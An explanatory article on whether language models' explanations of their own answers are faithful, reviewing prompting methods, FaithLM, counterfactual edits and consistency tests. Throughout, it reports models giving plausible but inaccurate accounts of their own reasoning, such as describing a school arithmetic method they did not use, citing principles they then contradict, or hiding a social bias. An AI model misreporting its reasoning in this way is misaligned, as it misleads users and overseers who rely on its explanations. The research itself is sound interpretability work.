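# Explanations of AI model behaviour written by AI models

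## What is an explanation of a model's behaviour, and what makes it faithful?

An explanation of a model's behaviour is an account of why the model gave a particular output or tends to give a certain kind of output. Researchers used to produce such accounts mainly with statistical tools that scored the parts of an input. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a user can also ask the model why it answered as it did, or ask a second model to explain the first, and get readable prose. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) welcomed being able to ask a model pointed questions, such as why it did not choose answer (A). They also put hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanation, first among the problems. The model whose behaviour needs explaining is called the target model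 (some researchers write "reference model" or "subject model"), and its account of its own answer is called a self-explanation.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the whole prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks the next token. The model adds that token to the end of the text and runs the computation again. If the prompt asks for a yes or a no, a single run may produce the decisive word, and the output doesn't show the arithmetic that determined it.

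The arithmetic passes through layers of small processing units, loosely modelled on neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model, in which the first layers pick out edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The numbers that a model computes along the way are its activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, change only in training.

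Training starts with pre-training. The developer feeds the model an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or with rewards for outputs that people prefer. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model will answer a medical question, so nobody can look them up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as inscrutable even to its developers.

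When we ask a model for its reasons, it runs the same procedure again. The question is added to the end of the text, and the model generates a reply token by token, using weights shaped by training on a vast number of explanations written by people. Nothing in the procedure forces the reply to match the arithmetic behind the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) infer in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a self-explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The mechanism alone probably does not prove so strong a conclusion, but it does mean that we need evidence that an explanation matches the computation, and can't rely on its fluency.

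### The forms an explanation can take

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, but the model gives them different answers. Suppose, using details from one of the profiles in the paper's test set, that both are men with non-anginal chest pain, a flat ST segment (a feature of the heart's electrical trace), normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Suppose also that the model answers "no heart disease" for the man in his forties and "heart disease" for the man in his sixties.

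An explanation of the answer about the older man could take any of these forms (the wording is invented):

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Free text | "At his age, a flat ST segment makes heart disease likely." |
| Highlighted words | "in his sixties", "flat ST segment" |
| Ranking of input features | age 0.6, ST segment 0.3, chest pain 0.1, everything else 0 |
| Counterfactual edit | Change "in his sixties" to "in his forties" and the answer becomes "no heart disease". |
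| General rule | The model answers "heart disease" for men over sixty with a flat ST segment. |

Free-text explanations can express the most, because they can include knowledge that the input does not contain. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives an example in which a dog runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in another. The correct label is "contradiction", and the free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that highlighting words in the input could not convey.

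Highlights are narrow, but they are easier to check. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the properties that researchers want them to have. A highlight should be compact and sufficient, meaning that the chosen words alone still lead to the prediction. A stricter standard also requires comprehensiveness, meaning that the highlight includes all the evidence for the prediction and the remaining words no longer support it.

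A ranking goes further and gives each feature a number. One way to get the number is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), points out that separate scores leave out connections between words. In a fact-checking example, "USA" in one passage and "California" in another matter as a pair, but their individual scores don't show this. The same problem could arise with the heart patients. If age changes the answer only when the ST segment is flat, then "age 0.6" is a poor description of what happened.

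A counterfactual edit is an explanation in the form of an altered input, so anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model on that input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts an edit written by the model as faithful if it changes that model's decision.

The first four rows of the table concern a single answer. Singh and colleagues call this local explanation. A general rule concerns the whole model. It commits its writer to far more, because it also covers patients nobody has yet asked the model about, and one counterexample is enough to damage it.

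A model writes a post-hoc rationale after its answer, so the rationale cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Since each new token depends on all the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer, though it may not in a given case.

### Who can write it

The target model is the obvious author of an explanation, and often the only convenient one, but a different model, called an explainer model, can write it instead. In the simplest arrangement, the explainer is given only inputs and outputs, such as a patient's details and the target model's answer. This requires no special access, which matters because, as Singh and colleagues note, many large models are reachable only through a text interface that exposes neither weights nor internal computations. An explainer given both patients and both answers can also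 work out that age made the difference, whereas the target model, given only the older man's case, has nothing to compare it with.

Another kind of explainer, an activation reader, works from the target's activations. In the design described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers run a prompt through the target model and collect activations from one of its layers. They insert these into a second model's input at reserved placeholder positions, next to a question in ordinary language, and the second model writes an answer. In the version that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines, the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Working from activations brings the explainer closer to the computation, but a correct report of what they contain can still mislead. The patient's age could be present in the activations, and an activation reader could report it correctly,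 while the target's answer depended on something else.

### Plausible and faithful

Plausibility and faithfulness are the two standards that matter most here for judging all of these. Both terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. It can have either property without the other.

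Here are two explanations that the model might write of its answer about the older heart patient:

- "A flat ST segment at his age points to heart disease. For a man in his forties with the same results, the answer would be no."
- "A flat ST segment can be a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, so heart disease is likely."

The explanation based on age is faithful, as far as the evidence shows, because it identifies the feature that changed the model's answer. The explanation about blood supply is only plausible. A doctor might well accept it, but the younger man has the same flat ST segment, and the model answered "no heart disease" for him. Anyone who relied on that explanation would incorrectly predict the model's answer for the younger man.

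Even in this simple case, a single switch might be chance, because a sampling step picks each token and the model can give different answers to the same prompt. A careful tester would give the model each patient's profile several times. Naming age is also only a minimum requirement for the explanation. An explanation that listed every item in the profile would meet it but tell the reader almost nothing.

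Researchers have found the same pattern in real models. Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One path inside the model estimated the sum, another computed the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

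Mayne and colleagues report a case from GPT-5.2, a 2025 OpenAI model. In a traffic dilemma, carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to carry straight on, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would carry straight on again.

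These examples raise two questions that people confuse in everyday speech: why is this answer right, and why did the model give it? "Six and nine make fifteen, so carry the 1" is a good explanation of why 95 is correct, but it is false as a description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the answer. The same confusion affects research data. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the explanations that researchers collect from people justify the true label. Agreement with them therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that training systems to write explanations from human examples favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

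A wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues observe. If a model misdiagnoses a patient because of his age and its explanation cites his age, the explanation is faithful even though the diagnosis is wrong. Such an explanation is arguably the most useful kind, since it shows a doctor where the mistake came from. Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

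Explanations can improve people's decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model relied on.

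Experiments show that one of the two properties can also improve while the other gets worse. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, guiding the models with rationales in one prompting condition made their edits smaller, by a normalised measure, and closer to the evidence that people would pick out, but less faithful by the study's own standard.

### Why there is no answer key

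Nobody has a set of correct answers against which to check explanations of a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. A developer can record all of the model's activations, but working out the reasons for its behaviour from those numbers is slow and gives only a partial account. In 2025 Anthropic said that this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and that its method captured a fraction of the total computation. Researchers have also built special tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, but Sun cautions that the ground truth in such work stays tied to those particular tasks.

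So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, in four main ways:

- They alter the input, for instance by deleting the words that the explanation names, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.
- They plant a cue, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the explanation acknowledges it when it sways the model.
- They let an observer read the explanation and measure how much better the observer then predicts the model's answers to related inputs.
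- They look inside the model and compare the explanation with its activations.

Each of these relies on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified several that researchers had mostly left unstated, including that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that either holds for large language models. Removing a comma can change an output. A model may also keep labelling a review as positive or negative after testers have removed every word that expresses an opinion, presumably because it falls back on what it absorbed in training. They acknowledge that this last observation can also be evidence against an explanation, since an explanation that attributed the answer to the deleted words looks false if the answer stays the same without them.

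Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so a strict standard of faithfulness would rule out all such explanations. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The answer also depends on the test used. When Sun trained models to score higher on one measure of faithfulness for chains of thought, their scores on other measures did not consistently improve, which suggests that different measures of faithfulness capture different things.

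## How is a model prompted to explain its own answer?

A single sentence in the prompt is enough to get a self-explanation. The wording of that sentence determines whether the model writes the explanation before or after the answer, and so whether the explanation could have influenced the answer. The invented prompts below show the basic arrangements, using the example of the heart patient in his sixties.

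| Arrangement | Sample prompt | What the model has processed before it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then answer | "Explain what these results suggest, then say whether he has heart disease." | The request and the explanation |
| Answer, then explain | "Does he have heart disease? Answer yes or no, then explain why." | The request |
| Both at once | "Fill in two fields: 'answer' and 'explanation'." | The request, plus the explanation if that field comes first |
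| Follow-up, same conversation | "Why did you give that answer?" | Neither |
| Follow-up, fresh conversation | "A model read this profile and answered yes. Why?" | Neither |

### What each order allows

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example in which a small open model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, explains before it answers. The model read that three people in costumes were playing musical instruments, and had to judge whether it followed that they were "playing music". It answered yes, with a probability of 100%. The researchers then changed "music" to "heartwarming music". The model wrote that the text did not describe the music as heartwarming, then answered that the statement might or might not be true, again with a probability of 100%.

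When a model explains before it answers, an explanation that names the word that changed the answer may also have helped to change it. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident in their answers when they explained first, so fewer edits to the input produced a partial shift in the probabilities. A model that explains first is therefore making a somewhat different decision from a model that just answers. Its explanation may describe that decision accurately but still be a poor guide to what the model does when it isn't asked to explain.

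A post-hoc rationale can only justify the answer or describe how it came about. Siegel and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if the answer depends on the explanatory text, which rules out post-hoc rationales. They call it explanatorily faithful if it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which a post-hoc rationale can be. For example, if the model answers "yes" and then correctly cites the man's age as decisive, the explanation is explanatorily faithful even though it came after the answer.

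When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't change the answer, but the request for one can, because the model processes the request before answering. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for an explanation made models less accurate, and one in which adding "Please answer this question" did too. These experiments don't directly measure faithfulness, but they mean that a careful tester should also run the prompt without the request. If the model answers "no heart disease" without the request and "heart disease" with it, its explanation can at best account for the second answer.

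When a prompt asks for an answer and an explanation together, the model still writes one before the other, because it generates one token at a time. A developer who moves the "explanation" field above the "answer" field has therefore changed the experiment, perhaps without noticing.

Asking for an explanation in a follow-up question can't affect the answer, because the model has already given it. If the follow-up comes in the same conversation, the model still has everything said earlier, including its answer, but in a new conversation it has only what the user pastes in. If an earlier remark such as "I'm fairly sure he's ill" swayed the answer and the user leaves it out, the explanation can't cite it. The model in a new conversation is in much the same position as an outside explainer with the same weights.

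The explanation may not support the answer, whichever arrangement the user picks. Zhao and Daumé measured the consistency of free-text explanations, meaning how strongly they support or oppose the predictions they accompany, using an extension of weight of evidence. More than 62% of the model-written explanations in their analysis lacked this consistency. They treat consistency as one aspect of faithfulness, and it is a fairly undemanding one, since a model could invent a consistent justification after the fact. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, people also often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

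### Worked examples and length

A prompt can also show the model what an explanation should look like. For the heart patient, it might begin with several solved cases, each in the form "Profile: … Answer: no. Explanation: His ST segment is normal", and end with the new profile. However, people wrote the explanations in the examples, and people may solve the task differently from the model.

Siegel and colleagues prompted 75 models to explain their own answers, giving ten solved examples in every prompt. For the 41 models trained to follow instructions, they tested prompts with and without human-written explanations in the examples, and varied the requested length from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". To measure faithfulness, they inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, ran the model again, and recorded whether its answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned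 the inserted word.

In one case, a model was given a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It answered that this was uncertain. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model switched to "yes" with a probability of about 94%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention "greyish". The explanation is plausible, but it applies equally well to the original sentence, for which the model gave a different answer.

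The human-written examples mostly changed how much the models wrote. On two of the three datasets, people's explanations were shorter than the ones instruction-trained models write on their own, and models that imitated people mentioned fewer of the inserted words, whether or not those words had changed the answer. On the third dataset, ECQA, a set of five-option common-sense questions, people's explanations were longer, and models that imitated them mentioned more of the inserted words. Imitating people raised faithfulness scores on one dataset and lowered them on another.

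Length is a problem for the measurement as well. An older test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only how often an explanation mentions a word that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input. Siegel and colleagues therefore also use a correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it. Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. The correlation is then:

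φ = √k · (T − F) / √[(kT + F) · (k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

Repeating the whole input no longer works, because it makes T and F equal, which leaves no correlation. But the result now depends on how often the inserted words matter, and that depends more on the experimenter's choice of words than on the explanations. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

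| Style | T | F | φ if 1.4% of words matter | φ if half of them matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Detailed | 90% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The concise style looks almost twice as faithful when influential words are rare, but the detailed style looks slightly more faithful when they are common. Siegel and colleagues saw the first effect when asking Qwen for concise explanations appeared to make it more faithful. I'd be wary of any claim that asking for short explanations improves faithfulness if it rests on this kind of correlation.

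Their remedy is to ask the same model for explanations of several lengths, plot T against F for each, and measure the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about what mattered, and 1 is perfect. Seen this way, an instruction about length mainly moves a model along its curve, since longer explanations omit less of what mattered but mention more that didn't. Larger models had better curves than smaller ones in the same family, but changing the wording of the prompt did not clearly improve the curve.

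The researchers acknowledge that on common-sense questions, a capable model's real reason is often the same as the reason a person would give, so a model trained to write explanations that people like could score well without reporting anything about itself.

### Asking for every influence, or for a contrast

Most explanations are selective, so a user might try the prompt "List every detail that affected your answer, including any that should not have." The final clause is included because the most important omissions are often embarrassing. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. It measures actual influence by having a second model change one concept in the input, such as a person's sex, and using a statistical model to estimate the effect on the answers. Some explanations hid social bias on a task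 designed to reveal it, and some gave misleading accounts of which evidence had affected decisions on medical questions.

An explanation can go wrong by omitting a real influence or by naming a false one. Asking the model to list every influence should reduce omissions, but it may lead the model to recite the whole profile. The same trade-off probably applies to the similar "very comprehensive" instruction in the experiments by Siegel and colleagues. Another weakness of their scoring is that it only checks whether the inserted word appears in the text. A model that wrote "his age is irrelevant" would get credit for mentioning age, even if age had determined the answer.

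Researchers disagree about how serious it is for a model's reasoning text to omit an influence on its answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an omission can make the text incomplete without making it unfaithful. That argument seems weaker when the user has explicitly asked for every influence.

A contrastive question, "Why A and not B?", narrows the request to a comparison with one alternative. This adds little when there are only two possible answers, since a reason for "heart disease" is already a reason against "no heart disease". It is more useful with several options. One ECQA question asks where you would take a magazine home from after paying, and its options include "bookstore" and "shop". The human-written explanation for "shop" is that shops sell many products, including magazines, and that the other options don't answer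 the question. Bookstores sell magazines too, so asking "Why shop and not bookstore?" would immediately show that the explanation gives no valid reason to reject "bookstore".

A model can still invent an answer to a contrastive question, but the answer is easier to test. If the model says it rejected "bookstore" because bookstores sell only books, a tester can add a sentence saying that this bookstore sells magazines and see whether the choice changes. Human explanations in ECQA often discuss the rejected options, and models that imitated them mentioned more of the inserted words, whether or not those words had influenced the answer. This is only indirect evidence about contrast, because those explanations were also longer, but it gives no reason to think that discussing the alternatives makes a model better at identifying what influenced its answer.

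### Splitting the question

Another approach changes how the model reaches its answer, so that less is left to explain. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes such a method. In its strictest version, the model breaks a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate context, and combines the answers. For the heart patient, the separate prompts might be "How strongly does a flat ST segment suggest heart disease?" and "How does the risk change between a man's forties and his sixties?" The model then receives both answers in a final prompt and gives a verdict.

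Answering the sub-questions separately keeps cues in the original question, such as the user's own guess, out of their prompts, so the guess can't influence how the model reads the ST segment. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that this made the stated reasoning considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, while keeping some of the accuracy gained from reasoning.

This mainly improves what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, meaning that the final answer depends more on the written steps. It improves the steps themselves less, because each sub-answer still comes from the same opaque computation and the model's choice of sub-questions may already reflect a bias. If no sub-question covers age, for example, the written steps will not show whether age mattered.

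### FaithLM: rewriting the explanation until it passes a test

All of the techniques so far leave the user to pick a wording and hope. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, instead give each explanation a score and use the score to improve it. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), sets out the procedure with this example:

1. The target model answers a question. Asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, it says no.
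2. An explainer model reads the question and the answer and writes an explanation: similar poles push each other away.
3. A language model writes the opposite: similar poles pull each other closer.
4. The target model answers the question again, with the opposite statement added to the prompt. It now says yes.
5. The size of the change is the explanation's score. If the answer has not flipped, the explainer sees its earlier attempts with their scores and tries to write a better one, for up to 20 rounds.

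The score is S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E), where X is the question, E is the explanation, ¬E is its opposite, and f is the target model's output. The reported results are the share of answers that flip.

In these experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the behaviour of two other, much smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. All four models date from 2023. The results therefore concern a way of prompting for explanations, and provide little evidence about whether a model can report on itself.

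In one example, rewriting raised an explanation's score from 0 to 1. The target model had answered "farmland" to a question about apple trees. The original explanation, that apple trees are likely to be abundant in farmland, more or less restates the answer. The rewritten explanation, that they need open spaces and fertile soil, states a fact that would be a reason to answer differently if it were false.

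A second loop improves the prompt that asks for the explanation in the same way. The explainer is given earlier prompts with their average scores over a sample of questions, and writes a new prompt intended to score higher. In an example of the format, a plain request for "objective explanations" scores 0.21, and a request for only the key reasoning or assumptions scores 0.53. The improved prompts also beat the hand-written ones on similar new datasets.

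On a set of medical exam questions, 96% of FaithLM's explanations passed the test, against 70% for explanations from a single request and 47% for the target's chain of thought. The comparison favours FaithLM, because it optimises the score that it reports and can make up to 20 attempts, while the single request gets one. The 2024 version also found that FaithLM's explanations were closer to human-written ones than those of competing methods. It calls this "truthfulness", but similarity to human explanations is evidence of plausibility.

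A deeper difficulty is that a flipped answer shows only that a statement in the prompt can sway the target, not that the target relied on the original fact when it first answered. Suppose the target had memorised that the answer to the magnet question is no. It might still switch to yes after reading that similar poles attract, because models often go along with statements in a prompt.

The opposite statement sometimes suggests a new answer. One question asks what a child felt after testing electricity, and the target had wrongly answered "cause fire". The opposite of its explanation began by saying that the model had correctly predicted that testing electricity would *not* cause a fire. That hint alone could explain any change in the target's answer. Chuang and colleagues say their theoretical analysis shows that the score is a sound estimator of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness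 by whether contradicting the explanation shifts the prediction. Even if the analysis is correct, that definition may not capture what produced the original answer.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test on the explanation alone. A model first answers the question from the explanation, without the original passage. A second prompt calls for the smallest edit to the explanation that would make a different answer correct, and the model then answers from the edited text. This avoids adding a false statement to the original question. However, it tests whether the explanation contains enough information to determine the answer, so a good justification invented after the answer was chosen could pass.

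A fairer trial of FaithLM would test its final explanations with a measure that was not used in the rewriting. If the explanation cites the heart patient's age, for example, the test could change his age and check how the target model responds. Sun found that training on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve the others, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain on such a test.

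Rewording a prompt also can't give the explainer any new information about the target's computation. In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) try to supply some by using attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, to guide the text. They report significantly more faithful explanations across several models, benchmarks and prompts. Sun likewise uses highlighted parts of the input to guide free-text explanations. Both approaches depend on identifying the right parts of the input.

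## Can a model point to the words that decided its answer, or the change that would reverse it?

A free-text reason such as "a flat ST segment points to heart disease" needs interpreting before anyone can test it. If the prompt instead asks for only a list of words or an edited input, a tester can check the explanation by running the model once more, with the words deleted or the edit made, to see whether the answer changes.

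That run has to take place in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the request for an edited input is still in the model's context, and the model may give the new answer only because the user has just asked for it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would be a particular number. With the basic version of the prompt, Mistral Small 24B (24 billion weights) reached the intended number 86% of the time when it solved its rewritten problems in the same conversation, and 0% of the time when it solved them in a fresh one.

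### Three checks on one film review

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) devised consistency checks for three kinds of self-explanation. In the first, the model lists the important words and the researchers blank them out. In the second, the model blanks out the important words itself (a redaction). In the third, the model makes an edit meant to reverse its answer (a counterfactual).

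In one example, Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, classifies a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film awful, complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent, and ends by calling it the worst film in a long time. The model can answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and it answers "negative".

| Explanation requested | What the model produced | Answer for the altered review | Result |
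|---|---|---|---|
| Important words | "Awful", "worst" | Negative | Fails |
| Redaction | Blanks in place of "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" | Negative | Fails |
| Counterfactual edit | An enthusiastic review of the same film | Positive | Passes |

The redaction clearly fails because it leaves "awful" and "worst" in place. The word list is harder to judge. The prompt asked for words without which the sentiment could not be determined. Most readers would pick the same two words as the model, but removing them leaves the complaints about the setting and the accent, which were apparently enough for the model to determine the sentiment. The list therefore fails as a reply to the prompt, although the two words may well have influenced the answer.

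The counterfactual passes but explains very little. Although the prompt asked for as few edits as possible, the model replaced almost the whole review with praise. Given a slightly different prompt, it kept the original sentences and changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best". It also swapped Australia with America and made Kelly's story "unimportant" to Australians. The answer flipped again, but the result doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

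Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five open models, all from 2023, across four tasks. They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly, because if a model mistakes a positive review for a negative one, a request to make the review negative can succeed without any edit.

No kind of explanation was reliable throughout. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were consistently faithful only for film reviews, and its word lists only for two other tasks, one of which asked very simple questions about where a character is. The wording of the prompts made little difference to this model. Its results also changed little when the prompt asked what "you" would classify the text as instead of asking for the text's sentiment, as one would expect if the model treats both as the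 same general question about the text.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the checks. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, applies all three in its work on training models to explain themselves.

### The words that people would pick

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, compared the phrases that models named as important with those that human annotators had marked. They used 200 excerpts from film reviews and 200 titles of food recalls, for which the model had to identify the type of hazard. In a sample conversation, Llama 3 8B is given a two-sentence review. The first sentence hints that a film could be a blast, and the second reads, "Alas, these are only hints." The model classifies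 the review as negative and names the second sentence as the most important phrase, a choice few people would dispute.

The researchers compared the explanations with the model's behaviour by masking the input a fifth at a time, starting with the words that were important according to the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, the answer should change early. They then masked the words in the opposite order, which should make the answer change late. This test is more forgiving than the all-or-nothing check on the Ned Kelly review because it takes account of when the answer changes.

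The named phrases often matched the annotators' choices, but they did not fully track what the model's decisions depended on. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found the same in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which tested models with 1B to 70B parameters on three tasks. They describe the extracted words as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Such a guess is least useful when the model has relied on something a person would ignore, which is when a user most needs the explanation.

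The counterfactual edits in *Mind the Gap* did not always change the model's answer either. Randl and colleagues therefore sampled several candidate edits at a high temperature, which makes the model's output more varied, and kept those that changed the answer. If each candidate has an independent 30% chance of changing the answer, nine candidates give a 96% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96). The researchers report that their method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, an established technique that scores each part of an input by running the model on many altered versions.

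This makes counterfactuals a practical tool, but their reliability comes from the check. If a different model wrote the candidate edits, the ones that passed would be just as informative about the target model. A high success rate after filtering is therefore no evidence that the target model understood its own decision.

### Edits that flip the answer, and edits that are no larger than needed

An edit can flip a model's answer and still explain it poorly, as the rewritten Ned Kelly review did. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore judge counterfactuals by two standards. An edit is valid if it flips the model's answer in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller edit would flip it.

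Minimality is very hard to establish for ordinary prose, because nobody can try every possible rewording. The researchers avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. In their heart disease task, a patient has an age, a sex, a blood pressure and a cholesterol level, each from a short list of values, which gives 1,936 possible patients. They ran each model on all of them to find its decision boundary, the line where its answers switched from "heart disease" to "no heart disease". They could then find the nearest patient on the other side.

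To measure the size of an edit, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and took the average:

d = (1/p) · Σ |change in feature k| / (range of feature k)

Here p is the number of features. The excess distance is d for the model's edit minus d for the smallest edit that would have worked.

In an invented example, a model answers "heart disease" for a man of 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 240, but its answer would switch if he were 55. Ages in the task run from 30 to 80, so this edit has a distance of (5/50)/4 = 0.025, and no permitted change is smaller. If the model instead proposes lowering his cholesterol to 225, the distance is also 0.025, but the edit is invalid if the answer stays the same. If it proposes a man of 30 with a blood pressure of 110 and cholesterol of 150, the answer will very probably flip, but the distance is 0.41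 and the excess is 0.38. A doctor would learn only that the model classifies a young man with low readings as healthy.

Seven models made mistakes of both kinds, depending on the prompt. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025:

| Task | Any edit: share that flip | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: share that flip | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
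| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

The excess distances cover only edits that changed the answer. When the prompt asked for any edit that would change the answer, o3 made much larger edits than necessary. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest such edit, most of its edits were too small to change the answer. No model found a smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

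Edits too small to change the model's answer are probably the more harmful kind, because they look precise. A patient told that slightly lower cholesterol would change the model's verdict may act on that, even though the verdict would stay the same.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the edits failed. To check whether an unstable boundary made the task impossible, they reworded the income question 50 times and reran Llama 3.3 70B, but 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic might explain some failures by weaker models, but probably not those by o3, which could pick the nearest of four candidates every time. The reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggested a different problem. In the 30 samples that the researchers read, it treated the boundary as belonging to some outside model and never tried to work out what its own answer would be. Explicit instructions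 to predict its own answers raised its share of valid edits on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on ordinary text and census details about people, and found that success depended on the task. With the basic prompt and a fresh conversation, six of the seven could edit film reviews so that their own verdicts flipped at least 84% of the time, but on maths problems no model reached its intended answer more than 13% of the time. A two-step prompt asked the model to identify the decisive parts of the problem and then change only those. This raised Mistral Small 24B's success rate on the maths problems from 0% to more than 70%, but none of the other six exceeded 10%. In one problem, a box of sweets weighs 16 pounds after several additions and multiplications, and a 70B Llama model had to change the problem so that the answer would be 25.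 It raised the initial weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When the model solved the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

In the maths tasks, a model writing a valid edit must work backwards from an answer to a suitable problem, and then solve that problem as it expected to. A failure may therefore result from weak arithmetic and be little evidence of whether the model could identify what its original answer depended on.

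### How far the results conflict

The 2026 experiments in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which cover ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, support a more favourable view. On film reviews, averaged over three prompt styles, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

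The edits also stayed fairly close to the original text. With the basic prompt, the largest model in each family scored between 0.77 and 0.88 for closeness, where 1 means the text is unchanged. About half of the changes these models made were to words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

The experiments differ in ways that explain much of the apparent disagreement:

| Source | Inputs | Models | How it measures the size of an edit |
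|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Two to four features per case | Seven, the smallest 27B | Distance beyond the smallest edit that works |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Six datasets, including maths | Seven, 7B to 70B | Share of the text changed |
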